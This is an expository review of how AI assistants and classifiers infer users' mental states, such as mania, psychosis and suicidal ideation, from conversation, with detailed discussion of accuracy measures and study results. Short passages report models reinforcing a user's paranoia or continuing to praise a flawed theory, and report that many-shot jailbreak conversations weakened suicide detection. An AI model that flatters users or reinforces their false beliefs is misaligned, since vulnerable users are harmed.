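# Inferring Users' Mental States from Conversation: Accuracy and Ethics

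## Mental states, symptoms and what a conversation can show

Assistants, the general-purpose chatbots built on large language models, now infer from text alone whether a user may be suicidal, psychotic, manic or badly short of sleep. Classifiers, separate models that sort messages, conversations or accounts into categories such as "possible suicidal intent", do the same. A positive result from either is a flag, and a flag can change the reply that the user receives. Much of the method comes from research on social media posts that began before assistants were widely used. The matter is urgent because assistants have hundreds of millions of users, some of them in crisis. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that well below one percent of users show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal planning in a given week, which is still a great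 many people.

In an invented exchange, a user writes to an assistant late one evening. They spend about two thousand words describing their discovery of a way to read tide tables that they say predicts earthquakes. They mention that they have not slept for three days and ask for help with a resignation letter to send in the morning. The assistant asks what they plan to live on, and the user answers that money will not be a problem once people see the results.

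A reader can conclude a fair amount from this. The user writes at length, makes a very large claim, reports three days without sleep and means to give up a salary within hours on the strength of the claim. The tide-table method is open to checking, and it is probably wrong. But a wrong theory is not a delusion, and most of what a doctor would want to know is missing:

- Whether "three days" is literal. It may mean no sleep at all, or three bad nights.
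- Whether the user feels tired.
- Whether any of this is out of character. Some people always write like this.
- What they have taken: coffee, a stimulant, a new steroid prescription.
- How long the resignation has been coming. It could be the end of a year's planning.
- Whether the user is describing themselves at all. Novelists send such messages, and so do people testing the assistant.

### The four states

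Mania is a period of abnormally high or irritable mood and energy. According to the entry on mania in StatPearls (2025), an online reference work for clinicians, it must last at least a week, unless the person needs hospital care, and involve a change in behaviour that drastically affects functioning. Hypomania is milder and lasts at least four days without a major loss of functioning. *Bipolar disorders in ICD-11* (Angst, Ajdacic-Gross and Rössler, 2020) compares the criteria in the two main diagnostic manuals, the American Psychiatric Association's DSM-5 and the World Health Organization's ICD-11. Both require a euphoric, irritable or expansive mood, raised activity or energy, and several of seven symptoms: talkativeness, flight of ideas, grandiosity, decreased need for sleep, distractibility, reckless behaviour, and an increase in sexual drive, sociability or goal-directed activity. DSM-5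 requires at least three of these symptoms, or four if the mood is only irritable.

A reader could use that list to tick off four items for the tide-table user: the two thousand words, the world-changing discovery, the missing sleep and the resignation by morning. The evidence for each is weak. For instance, decreased need for sleep means feeling rested after very little sleep, so a user who lies awake exhausted does not have it. The text also doesn't show whether the user meets the conditions that come before the list, because it doesn't establish their mood, their energy over the past week or how they normally behave.

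Manic symptoms are also far more common than mania. Angst and colleagues applied the ICD-11 definitions to 475 people from a Swiss cohort, whom researchers had interviewed repeatedly up to the age of about 50. After they weighted the sample to represent the population, 5.4% had had a manic episode and 9.9% a hypomanic one. Another 27.7% had had manic symptoms without ever reaching either threshold.

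Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality. *Understanding Psychosis*, from the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), lists its typical signs as delusions (false beliefs, such as that people on television are sending one special messages), hallucinations and incoherent speech. Behaviour often changes beforehand, and the warning signs NIMH lists include reduced sleep and "unusual or overly intense ideas", a phrase that also describes many people who are not developing psychosis. Psychosis can be part of schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or severe depression. Medication, drugs or lack of sleep can also cause it in people who never receive a psychiatric diagnosis.

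Suicidal ideation covers a range. StatPearls' *Suicidal Ideation* (2026) describes one end as a general wish to be dead with no method, plan or intent. The other end is a detailed plan with a settled intention to act, which clinicians treat as an emergency. The tide-table exchange contains no evidence of either.

Sleep deprivation, the simplest of the four, means having had too little sleep to function normally, whatever the cause. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), in *Sleep Deprivation and Deficiency*, distinguishes it from sleep deficiency, a broader term that also covers sleep at the wrong time of day, poor sleep and sleep disorders. About one in three US adults report not getting enough rest or sleep, so sleep deprivation alone doesn't show that someone is ill. The StatPearls entry on sleep deprivation (2026) treats sleep loss as a symptom and tells clinicians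 to look for its cause, which may be depression, anxiety, sleep apnoea, chronic pain or substance abuse.

### How the states run into each other

Across 17 studies of the run-up to manic episodes, disturbed sleep was the most robust early symptom, with a median prevalence of 77%, according to the review *From Pharmacological Trigger to Manic State*. The review also describes a proposed loop in which triggers cause mania by reducing sleep, and the mania then reduces sleep further. The evidence that lost sleep causes mania is weaker than the evidence that it is an early sign, because most of it relies on patients' memories. The most-cited prospective study found that a sleep deficit predicted depressive symptoms over six months but did not predict mania. Another review, *Trauma, Hyperarousal, and Sleep*, calls the link "not deterministic", and many people with bipolar disorder lose sleep without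 then having an episode.

Mania can include psychosis. Aminoff, Onyeka and colleagues (2022) drew on 54 studies in *Lifetime and point prevalence of psychotic symptoms in adults with bipolar disorders*, and call delusions and hallucinations common in the disorder. A later meta-analysis, *Comorbid Schizophrenia and Psychotic Symptoms in Patients With Bipolar Disorder*, estimates that 53% of people with bipolar disorder have psychosis at some point, though results varied widely between the studies it used. The delusions are often grandiose. StatPearls gives the example of patients who believe they are knowledgeable professionals in a field where they have no background, which closely resembles an amateur with a theory of earthquakes.

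Sleep loss can also cause psychosis without first causing mania. *Severe Sleep Deprivation Causes Hallucinations and a Gradual Progression Toward Psychosis* (Waters, Chiu and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 21 studies in which 760 healthy people stayed awake for between one and eleven nights. Most of the long experiments are old because ethics rules now forbid them. Irritability, anxiety and visual distortions began within 24 to 48 hours, complex hallucinations and disordered thinking after 48 to 90 hours, and delusions after 72 hours. One volunteer believed he was on secret missions for the president. Sleep cleared the symptoms in many cases but not all. All the participants in several small studies had distorted perceptions or hallucinations, compared with 11% of 350 soldiers kept awake for 112 hours.

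If the tide-table user's "three days" is literal, lack of sleep alone might explain a strange belief. The message also fits a manic episode with sleeplessness as a symptom, or a healthy enthusiast who exaggerates. Suicidal ideation is also worth considering, even where the text shows no sign of it. According to StatPearls, an estimated 90% of people who die by suicide have a psychiatric disorder, most often a mood disorder.

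### Four tasks under one name

"Detection" can refer to any of four tasks, which differ in difficulty and in the evidence that would count as success.

One task is noticing a symptom in text. Any competent reader can mark "I have not slept for three days" as a report of sleeplessness. The reference label, the judgement or record against which researchers score a detector, is in this case just another reader's mark on the same words. The task is harder when the user never states the symptom outright. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for high-risk mental health conversations, assumes that risk may emerge gradually, through talk of hopelessness, isolation, fear or growing substance use. A model can therefore pass a test made of single, explicit crisis messages and still miss most of the important signs of risk in a long conversation.

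Judging whether someone is manic, psychotic or suicidal now is a different task. Scoring that judgment requires an assessment of the person at about the same time, and the person's words may not contain enough detail to judge from. *COMPASS 2.0* (2026) compared what people said with their own answers to symptom questionnaires. Speech tracked overall distress moderately well, with correlations of 0.49 in one group of participants and 0.60 in another, but it barely distinguished individual symptoms. With overall severity removed, the score for a given symptom in speech correlated only slightly more with the person's answer about that symptom than with their answers about other symptoms (a difference of 0.005 to 0.073). These analyses were exploratory, but they suggest that a system may correctly detect that someone is unwell while misidentifying their symptoms. Researchers rarely test for this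 error. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation* (2026) notes that most evaluations of language models in mental health check accuracy against a single reference, often a self-report score, and do not test whether the model is detecting the condition in question or distress in general.

Diagnosing a disorder also requires establishing a time course and ruling out other causes. A person with bipolar disorder is well for much of their life, so "has bipolar disorder" and "is manic tonight" need different labels. Research on social media has tended not to separate them. *Linguistic trajectories of bipolar disorder on social media* (2025) points out that earlier work ignored when users were diagnosed, and so mixed people approaching a first episode with people in the middle of one and people years past it. The labels can also be poor. Some studies count a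 person as depressed because they belong to a depression forum or write that they have depression, and *Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research* (2025) reports that such proxies agree poorly with outside evidence. It recommends a structured or semi-structured interview by a clinician. *Large Language Models in Mental Health* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviews 92 studies and describes clinical validation in the field as limited. In the social media research it covers, some labels come from users' own disclosures and others from clinicians who rate the posts without interviewing the people who wrote them.

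The remaining task is predicting a future act, and the only adequate label for that is what the person goes on to do. According to official US figures in StatPearls, 12.3 million adults had suicidal thoughts in 2021, 3.5 million made a plan, 1.7 million attempted suicide and 48,183 people died by suicide. That is roughly one death for every 255 adults with suicidal thoughts. The ratio is crude, since some people attempt suicide without earlier suicidal thoughts and others hide them. Even so, if a system recognised suicidal thoughts perfectly, an operator who read each flag as a forecast of death within the year would be wrong well over 99% of the time.

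A system could correctly label every symptom in the tide-table message and still have no basis for saying that the writer has bipolar disorder or that the letter will go out in the morning.

### What a clinician has besides the words

A psychiatrist who met the tide-table user would first ask about earlier episodes, illness in the family and what the user is like in an ordinary month. Mania is by definition a change from a person's usual state, and a single conversation provides no baseline for comparison. An assistant that stores earlier chats has a partial baseline.

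The psychiatrist would also see and hear the user. Clothing, restlessness and self-care all count as evidence, and so does pressured speech. *Mania*, a clinical guide by Lenihan, Ruble and Jamison, describes pressured speech as rapid and difficult to interrupt. A typed message arrives whole, so it can't show whether the user would be difficult to interrupt.

Clinicians can also ask informants, such as relatives, friends or colleagues, to describe the person from outside. Informants matter more in mania than in most conditions because people in a manic phase generally do not realise that anything is wrong. StatPearls says the problem is mainly noticed by others, sometimes by strangers or the police, and ICD-11 likewise refers to a change that would be apparent to people who know the individual well. A text system usually has only the user's own account, and a user in a manic phase is the person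 least able to describe the problem. Clinicians can also order tests, because caffeine, cocaine, amphetamines, steroids and an overactive thyroid can all cause symptoms that look like mania. The standard work-up includes thyroid tests and a urine drug screen.

Software can partly supply only one item on this list, follow-up questions. For poor sleep, StatPearls suggests asking whether the trouble occurs despite enough time and opportunity to rest, and whether it impairs the person during the day. An assistant can ask the tide-table user both questions, which a classifier scoring a finished transcript cannot do, and the answers would rule out many of the possible explanations. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between active assessment, where the model questions the person, and passive assessment, where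 it reads what the person has already written. It concludes that language models can assist under controlled conditions but cannot yet replace validated instruments or clinical judgement where the stakes are high. Many of the studies it covers used GPT-4 or older models, so its conclusion may be somewhat out of date about how skilled models are, but even a better model cannot run a blood test or phone one of the user's relatives.

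### How to measure accuracy

Suppose 1,000 users write to an assistant, 20 of them are manic, and a detector flags some of them. These numbers are hypothetical.

| | Manic | Not manic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The base rate is how common the condition is in the group, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of true cases that the detector flags: 16 of 20, or 80%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it leaves alone: 882 of 980, or 90%. Positive predictive value, also called precision, is the share of flags that are correct: 16 of 114, or 14%. Six out of seven flags in this example fall on someone who is not manic, although the detector is right about 898 people in 1,000. (A detector that flagged nobody would be right about 980.)

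F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It ranges from 0 to 1 and stays close to whichever of precision and recall is lower. Here it is 0.24. F1 does not count the 882 people correctly classified as negative.

Sensitivity and specificity describe how the detector treats each group. Positive predictive value depends on the base rate as well:

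positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

If researchers test the same detector on a dataset in which half the users are manic, it flags 400 of the 500 manic users and 50 of the other 500. Its positive predictive value rises to 89% and its F1 to 0.84. Both measures fall when a condition is rarer. OpenAI gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000, for which even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. With sensitivity and specificity both at 99%, about one flag in a hundred would be correct.

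## How language models and classifiers judge a user's state

A conversation contains several kinds of evidence about the person typing, but a typical assistant has access to only some of them. The tide-table exchange includes examples of most of these kinds.

| Evidence | In the tide-table chat | Can an assistant see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit statement | Three days without sleep | Yes |
| Indirect statement | Money will not be a problem | Yes, but it needs interpretation |
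| Topic | Earthquakes, a resignation | Yes |
| Word choice | Absolute or grandiose terms | Yes |
| Coherence between sentences | Whether each step of the method follows from the last | Yes |
| Message length | Two thousand words | Yes |
| Timing | Late evening, and the gaps between messages | Only if the developer supplies timestamps |
| Change from earlier writing | Whether this user normally writes two lines | Only through stored chats or notes |

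Explicit statements need little interpretation, but indirect ones can be ambiguous. A user who asks who would look after their dog may be considering suicide or planning a holiday. The topic alone is weak evidence of a user's state, because students, novelists and worried parents all ask about suicide.

A detector can misread word choice if it confuses who is speaking to whom. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, had a language model search chats with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, for users who treated Claude as an authority over them. The model also flagged chats in which users had ordered Claude to call them "Master", although these users were claiming authority over Claude. Disjointed sentences are also ambiguous. They can be a sign of disorganised thought, but dictation and phone keyboards produce them too. Sharma and colleagues instructed their model not to automatically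 treat typos or informal style as distress.

Operators have the timing of messages. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used ChatGPT records that users had requested from OpenAI, and those records include when each message was created. The model receives this information only if the developer includes it in the input. Without timestamps, forty messages sent over a month look the same to the model as forty sent in one night.

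### The assistant's own reading

An assistant judges its user while writing a reply. Its input is the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far and any stored notes about the user. The model need not produce a verdict such as "possibly manic", and the judgement may show only in the reply. In a harmless example from *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a user mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar. The model gives the rate against the euro, so it has evidently inferred that the user is French.

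An assistant that infers a user's state during a chat can draw on the whole conversation and ask a question when the evidence is unclear. But nobody can correct the inference because nobody sees it. Choi and colleagues mention the case of a model that infers that a user is paranoid and then reinforces the user's unfounded fears.

The assistant's own earlier replies are also part of its input. Anthropic tests new Claude models by having them continue real conversations that older models began, sometimes badly. It finds this a harder test because a model treats the earlier dialogue as its own and tends to stay consistent with it. An assistant that has praised the earthquake method for thirty messages may therefore keep praising it.

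### A separate classifier

A second model can judge a user's state without having to stay consistent with earlier replies, because it didn't write them. On Claude.ai, Anthropic runs a small model that scans active conversations for content about suicide and self-harm. When it flags a conversation, a banner with crisis resources appears.

The classifier is designed to detect more than suicidal users. According to Anthropic's published protocol, it detects moments when support resources may help, including when a user asks how to help someone else in distress and when fiction has significant themes of suicide or self-harm. The classifier is therefore working as designed if it triggers the banner for a novelist who is drafting a scene about a suicide but is not in distress.

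That makes the classifier's accuracy hard to state in one number. The same flags could have a very high positive predictive value for "this chat concerns suicide" but a low one for "this user is suicidal." Anthropic publishes some high percentages, such as Claude Opus 4.5 responding appropriately to 98.6% of single messages with clear risk, but these measure the quality of Claude's replies, not the classifier's accuracy.

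### Counting across large samples

Developers also run detectors over large samples of past conversations to estimate how common a problem is. This doesn't change any user's chat. In October 2025, OpenAI initially estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania.

Small measurement errors can distort rates this low. If every user were healthy, a detector that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would still produce a rate of 0.1%, which is higher than the estimate. OpenAI acknowledges that small differences in measurement can significantly affect its figures and that the figures may change substantially. Besides estimating these rates, it tests its models on conversations selected for difficulty.

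### Judgements that build up through memory

Memory features let an assistant carry information about a user from one chat to the next. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) describes a research tool that makes this process visible, using a user's exported chat history. The tool extracts factual records from the messages and retrieves related ones from earlier chats. A model then writes hypotheses that go beyond the records, gives each a level of confidence, and revises them as new evidence arrives. It might tentatively infer from one late-night chat that the tide-table user sleeps badly, then after three more infer with high confidence that they stop sleeping whenever they have a new idea, which is much closer to what a psychiatrist would ask about.

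Commercial assistants already store a lot of this kind of material. Dash and colleagues examined 2,050 memories from 65 ChatGPT users and found that 96% were saved without an explicit request from the user. 52% contained psychological information, such as a user's fear of failure, particularly over major career decisions. Health information appeared in the memories of 35% of these users, although OpenAI's stated policy is not to save sensitive details proactively.

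The share of memory entries that concern health is less certain. Dash and colleagues' figures imply about 4%, whereas *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports health disclosures in 41% of the entries in its sample. The studies had different participants and probably defined health information differently. Dash and colleagues also used a language model to sort the entries into legal categories of personal data, and it agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time.

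Stored judgements can go wrong in opposite directions. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark for errors that memory introduces, includes cases where an assistant treats an early, tentative impression as a stable diagnosis even though the user's symptoms have changed, and others where it uses its past reassurance to play down a new problem, such as six weeks of waking up heavy and unmotivated. If a stored note described the tide-table user as "an enthusiastic amateur scientist", an assistant could mistake a manic episode for normal behaviour, while a note reading "possibly manic" could lead it to treat next year's holiday plans as a symptom.

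Developers have good reason to look beyond a user's latest message. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes updates meant to help ChatGPT recognise risk that emerges over time, through "subtle or evolving cues" that might mean little on their own.

### How developers build detectors

Most of these systems depend on a written definition of what to look for. OpenAI's definitions, which it calls taxonomies, describe in detail the properties of sensitive conversations and the replies the company does and does not want. Its mental health taxonomy covers signs of psychosis and mania, along with less severe signals such as an isolated delusion.

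The quickest way to turn a guide into a detector is to put it in a capable model's prompt and request a rating. Developers often add worked examples to show where one category ends and the next begins. Li and colleagues also describe prompts that split an assessment into steps: presenting one questionnaire item, interpreting the answer, updating the hypothesis about the person and choosing the next question. Prompting doesn't require a large set of labelled conversations, and a developer can change the definition by editing a paragraph. But small changes in wording can alter the results, which Li and colleagues count among the main unresolved problems.

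Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights on labelled examples until its outputs match the labels. It suits small models that are cheap to run and must process every message. However, a fine-tuned model learns whatever separates the labelled groups, which may not be the condition. If the positive examples come from a forum for bipolar disorder and the negative ones from a cooking forum, the model could score very well by detecting mentions of lithium. It would then miss a first episode in someone who has never heard of the drug.

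### Reading a model's picture of its user

Another method uses the assistant's hidden states, the long lists of numbers that represent the text as the language model processes a conversation. A small classifier, called a probe, takes these numbers as input and predicts something about the user, such as their age or level of education.

Probes can perform much better in tests than in use. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained some probes on short prompts that each opened with a planted cue about the user. These probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each category, when tested on similar prompts, but only about 0.4 on natural conversations. A probe for suicidal intent trained only on blunt declarations might well fail in the same way.

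Holmov and colleagues' own method learns from natural conversations:

1. They ask a model multiple-choice questions about the user of a conversation and record the probability that it gives each answer.
2. They compress the model's hidden state *h* into a list of 128 numbers, *v* = *Ah*.
3. They give a second copy of the model the same question without the conversation, and add the compressed list to its hidden state *h*′, which becomes *h*′ + *Bv*.
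4. They adjust *A* and *B*, leaving both copies of the model unchanged, until the second copy's answers match the first's.

The second copy can match those answers only if *v* contains what the first copy inferred about the user. Probes trained this way scored between 0.66 and 0.72 on natural conversations, depending on the model and whether the probe read *v* or the full hidden state.

The researchers could also edit the inference by changing *v*. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, this flipped the model's answer about the chosen attribute 78% of the time. The edits also flipped its answers about other attributes 37% of the time on average. Changing the intent a model had inferred changed whether it refused the same harmful request, so an unspoken judgement about a user can alter how an assistant treats them.

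These probes recover what the model has inferred, and the model may be wrong. Choi and colleagues tested a related kind of decoder on real conversations whose participants had reported their gender. The decoder's output matched the gender implied by the model's later replies 73% of the time, but matched the participant's reported gender only 61% of the time. Mania is surely harder to infer than gender. With a perfect readout, a developer could audit whether an assistant was treating someone as manic, but would still need another way to find out whether the person was manic.

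### What the reference labels measure

Finding that out requires a reference label, and different labels measure different things. Suppose the tide-table user really is at the start of a first manic episode. Researchers could label them in at least five ways:

- **Forum membership** records which communities a person joins. This user has joined none for bipolar disorder, so the label is negative. A relative who joined one to learn about the illness would count as positive.
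- **Self-report** records what people notice about themselves and are willing to disclose. The user feels wonderful and says so.
- **Crowd ratings** record how a message strikes ordinary readers, who might well call this one manic.
- **Clinician ratings of the text** add training but no further facts. A careful psychiatrist might write "possible mania, needs assessment".
- **Medical records** depend on contact with health services. This user hasn't seen a doctor, so the record is blank.

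A detector that correctly flagged this user would count as wrong under three of the five labels. Conversely, someone with an old diagnosis could be positive on the forum, self-report and medical labels while showing no symptoms.

Clinicians also disagree with each other. When OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists whether ChatGPT's replies in serious mental health conversations were desirable, they agreed 71–77% of the time. Random yes-or-no answers would agree half the time. The clinicians were rating replies, not diagnosing users, so they might agree more or less often on whether someone was manic. Still, their disagreement limits how much we can learn from a score based on one expert's opinion. If two clinicians disagree about a quarter of cases, a system that matches one of them perfectly will be wrong about a quarter of cases according to the other.

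### Rating vulnerability in 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues combined several of these methods in a study mainly about disempowerment, by which they mean that a chat may leave users with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that do not fit their own values. They also rated how vulnerable each user seemed, because vulnerability might make such harm more likely.

The researchers took about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model discarded those with little relevance, such as purely technical work, and kept 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the remaining conversations on seven scales from "none" to "severe", using written guides with examples. The researchers saw only summaries of groups of conversations, not the raw chats.

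The vulnerability guide covers more than mental illness. A parent whose eight-year-old has just been diagnosed with leukaemia rates as moderate. Suicidal thoughts, even passive ones, rate as severe, as does complete social isolation with despair. Good support lowers a rating, and being under 18 typically raises it by one level. The guide lets the model infer unstated distress from a user's circumstances, which the guides for the other scales do not.

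About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability. Sharma and colleagues calculate that an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 300,000 such conversations. The number of people affected could be smaller, because one user in a long crisis could account for many conversations.

To check the ratings, one human labeller scored 50 conversations on all seven scales, giving 350 comparisons. Opus 4.5 matched the human exactly in 74% of them and came within one level in 96%. The 96% figure is weak evidence of accuracy, because on a four-level scale a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". With only one labeller, the check also can't show how often two humans would have agreed.

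The check is even weaker evidence for the rate of one in 300. If the whole process wrongly gave a severe rating to one conversation in 600, half of all the severe ratings would be false. A check of fifty conversations, chosen to include many severe cases, cannot measure an error rate that small. The process also misses cases. In a separate test, the small model discarded 9% of the conversations that the larger one would have rated moderate or severe for vulnerability or a related risk factor. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

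They also applied the ratings to more than 500,000 conversations on which users had left feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, and rated vulnerability rose substantially over that time. The users may have been in more trouble, though the researchers think this is unlikely. They may also have grown more comfortable talking about it, or a different set of people may have started leaving feedback. The ratings can't distinguish between these explanations, because a user who hides their distress and a user who has none can write the same thing.

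## Detecting suicidal thoughts

Two hours into a conversation about other things, a user may mention in a single sentence that they want to die. In *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models still detect such a statement. They preregistered the study, committing to a plan before collecting the results.

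The researchers took 400 clinician-validated statements, some expressing suicidal ideation and some not. They inserted these into eight transcripts, five of psychotherapy and three synthetic, after 0 to 200 speaker turns. Forty-nine models and eight clinicians then did the same yes-or-no classification.

Every family of models did worse the later the statement came in the conversation. Larger and newer models did better but still declined. The clinicians' mean F1 was 0.86 at both 0 and 200 turns, but eight of the nine proprietary models still scored higher than they did at 200 turns.

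Both findings hold because one concerns the change in a score and the other its level. A model that falls from 0.95 to 0.90 (invented figures) has got worse but is still ahead of a clinician who stays at 0.86. Someone deciding whether a model or a person should read the transcripts needs to know the level. The decline matters to developers who have tested a model only on single messages, because that test will overstate how well the model does in a long chat.

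The decline depended on the content of the conversations as well as their length. When the researchers ran twelve of the best models on conversations of up to 1,500 turns, the drop was largest in adversarial conversations. Restating the instructions raised F1 by a median of 0.12 in therapy transcripts, recovering 89% of the loss. It raised F1 by 0.08 and recovered only 38% in a condition abbreviated "MSJ", presumably many-shot jailbreaking (filling the conversation with examples of a model misbehaving). In therapy transcripts, then, the models could probably still interpret the sentence but followed the instructions less closely, which a developer can easily fix by repeating them.

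The experiment made detection easier than it is in ordinary use by telling the models what to look for. An assistant helping with a resignation letter may have no such instruction. The experiment also put all the evidence in one inserted statement, whereas the viewpoint article *It is the journey not the destination* argues that risk often accumulates over a long dialogue without any single tipping point.

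### Results by type of text

Scores vary widely with the kind of text used. *Evaluating Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT) models for suicide risk assessment* (Holley, Daly and colleagues, 2025) used journal entries that a language model had invented. *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment* (Vowels, Vohra and colleagues, 2026) used short case descriptions based on survey answers from people who had lived through suicidality or self-harm, partner violence, or substance misuse.

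Other studies used text that people wrote for their own purposes. *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* (Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) used transcripts from krisenchat, a German crisis text line for young people. *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* (Bloom, Treves and colleagues, 2026) used what teenagers typed on their phones, including messages and web searches. *Ensemble of Domain-Specific Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models* (Kallstenius, Duvernoy and colleagues, 2026) used posts from Reddit and Twitter.

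| Text | Sample | Reference label | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented journal entries | 125 entries | Consensus of five clinicians on whether to intervene | Five GPT models voting together: sensitivity 94%, specificity 91% |
| Case descriptions | 52 on suicidality or self-harm | The person's own rating of their past risk | Same severity level: GPT-4 80%, Claude 3 Sonnet 78% |
| Crisis-line transcripts | 100 transcripts | Majority vote of four trained counsellors | Mixtral-8x7B: balanced accuracy 0.80 for suicidal ideation |
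| Phone keyboard entries | 171,468 entries from 22 adolescents | Trained coders | Word list: sensitivity 86%, positive predictive value 57%. GPT-4o mini: 86% and 36% |
| Social media posts | 12,178 test posts, 2,000 of them labelled suicidal | The source forum or the writer's self-description | Share missed: GPT-4o mini 32.5%, best combined system 1.9% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so guessing scores 0.5. The rows use different measures and labels, so they can't be used to rank the systems. Most of the models are much less capable than current ones.

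The models scored very well on the journal entries, but many of the entries were easy to judge. On the 21 entries where the clinicians felt most confident, they agreed with each other perfectly and the models matched every decision. On the 42 where they felt least confident, their agreement on the exact level of risk was barely better than chance, and 83% of the models' decisions on whether to intervene matched the clinicians' consensus. GPT-4o mini wrote the entries and was also one of the five models that judged them, which may have made the suicidal entries easier for it to recognise.

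The case descriptions were even easier, because each had one main risk and often named it outright. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet identified the type of risk in all 180. The suicidality example that Vowels and colleagues print states that the woman has suicidal thoughts and has made vague plans. Every description came from someone who had lived through one of the three risks, so the test could not measure how often the models would raise a false alarm. Agreement on severity was lowest for suicidality and highest for partner violence (88% for GPT-4 and 86% for Claude). The people behind the suicidality cases rated the descriptions of their own experience only 3.14 out of 5 for accuracy on average, so inaccurate descriptions may explain some of the disagreement.

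The results were much worse on real crisis-line transcripts. Thomas and colleagues had Mixtral-8x7B, an older open model, fill in a 16-item nursing scale that covers risk factors such as hopelessness, a suicide plan and previous attempts. The model read up to five relevant passages retrieved by their software, rather than whole transcripts, which could run to thousands of messages.

When the researchers asked the scale's questions without examples, the model found only 4% of the suicide plans and categorised only 6% of the very-high-risk cases correctly. With worked examples, it categorised 31% of those cases correctly. Some of its reasoning was incoherent. In one case it noted that the patient had confirmed a suicide plan, then concluded that there was no explicit expression of current suicidal ideation. It was far better at detecting whether someone heard voices, and found every case when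 given examples. People tend to report voices outright, whereas a rater has to infer hopelessness from the whole conversation. The counsellors found some judgements hard too. Their agreement was 0.91 for low risk but 0.63 for high risk, where 1 is perfect.

In the phone entries, a list of words and phrases found as many of the suicide-related entries as GPT-4o mini did, with far fewer false positives. Bloom and colleagues built the list from older ones made for crisis and telehealth services and added teenage slang. Its F1 was 0.68 on these entries, of which only 0.44% were about suicide. In a younger group at lower risk, where 0.06% of entries were about suicide, F1 fell to 0.40, mostly because of the lower base rate.

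The social media study has the lowest miss rate and probably the least reliable labels. Posts were labeled suicidal based on the forum they came from or what their authors said about themselves. Without extra training, GPT-4o mini missed about a third of these posts, but it had to choose one of nine categories, so calling a suicidal post "depression" counted as a miss. After fine-tuning, it missed 9.1%. A much simpler classifier based on word frequencies and lists of symptom terms missed 2%. Combining the two reduced this to 1.9%, which was not a significant improvement over the simple classifier alone.

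Kallstenius and colleagues warn that an unknown and possibly large share of this accuracy reflects the vocabulary and habits of each forum. They also couldn't prevent posts by the same author from appearing in both the training and test sets. Another study led by Kalinich, described in *Beyond the Flag* (2026), supports the warning. It tested 127 open models on synthetic cases reviewed by psychiatrists. Newer, larger models did better, but versions tuned for mental health, medicine or safety weren't reliably better than the models they came from. Specialized training seems to help most when the test resembles the training data, and a developer can't count on messages from the public to do so.

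### Explicit and implicit ideation

Suicidal ideation is explicit when a person states a wish or plan to die, and implicit when it comes out indirectly, through metaphor, numbness or detachment. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a test of implicit ideation in *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?* They had GPT-4 write more than 1,200 messages, each combining an association such as "me" with "death", a distorted pattern of thought such as all-or-nothing thinking, and a source of stress such as a financial crisis. One message compares life to an overlong film whose ending the speaker may not want to see. For comparison, they took 309 explicit posts from Reddit's suicide forum.

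Eight models replied to the messages, and GPT-4 judged the replies. A reply passed only if it clearly encouraged the user to seek professional or social support. It also had to avoid dismissing the user's feelings, deepening their distress, giving generic reassurance or promoting reliance on AI. The researchers then repeated the test with a hint in the instructions that the other person seemed to be going through something difficult. These are the pass rates for four of the models:

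| Model | Implicit | Implicit, with the hint | Explicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78% | 92% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52% | 62% | 96% |
| GPT-4o mini | 31% | 56% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 12% | 34% | 66% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the models mostly can respond appropriately but fail to detect the cue. That is plausible, since the hint helped most where the cue was subtle. But the hint might just make a model recommend professional help to everybody. The test can't rule this out because it included no messages from people who were sad or tired but not suicidal. The gap between implicit and explicit messages may also partly reflect their sources, since GPT-4 wrote the implicit ones and real people wrote the explicit ones.

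Scoring a model's replies also fails to separate detecting suicide risk from responding well to it. A model might detect the risk and still reply badly, for instance by withdrawing from the conversation, a danger that *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) describes.

The problem persists in newer models. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, 2026) examined replies from five models, including GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek-V3.2, to 2,046 messages from public mental health datasets. All five handled indirect or ambiguous signals poorly. The models received each message without any earlier conversation, which would make an indirect remark harder for anyone to interpret.

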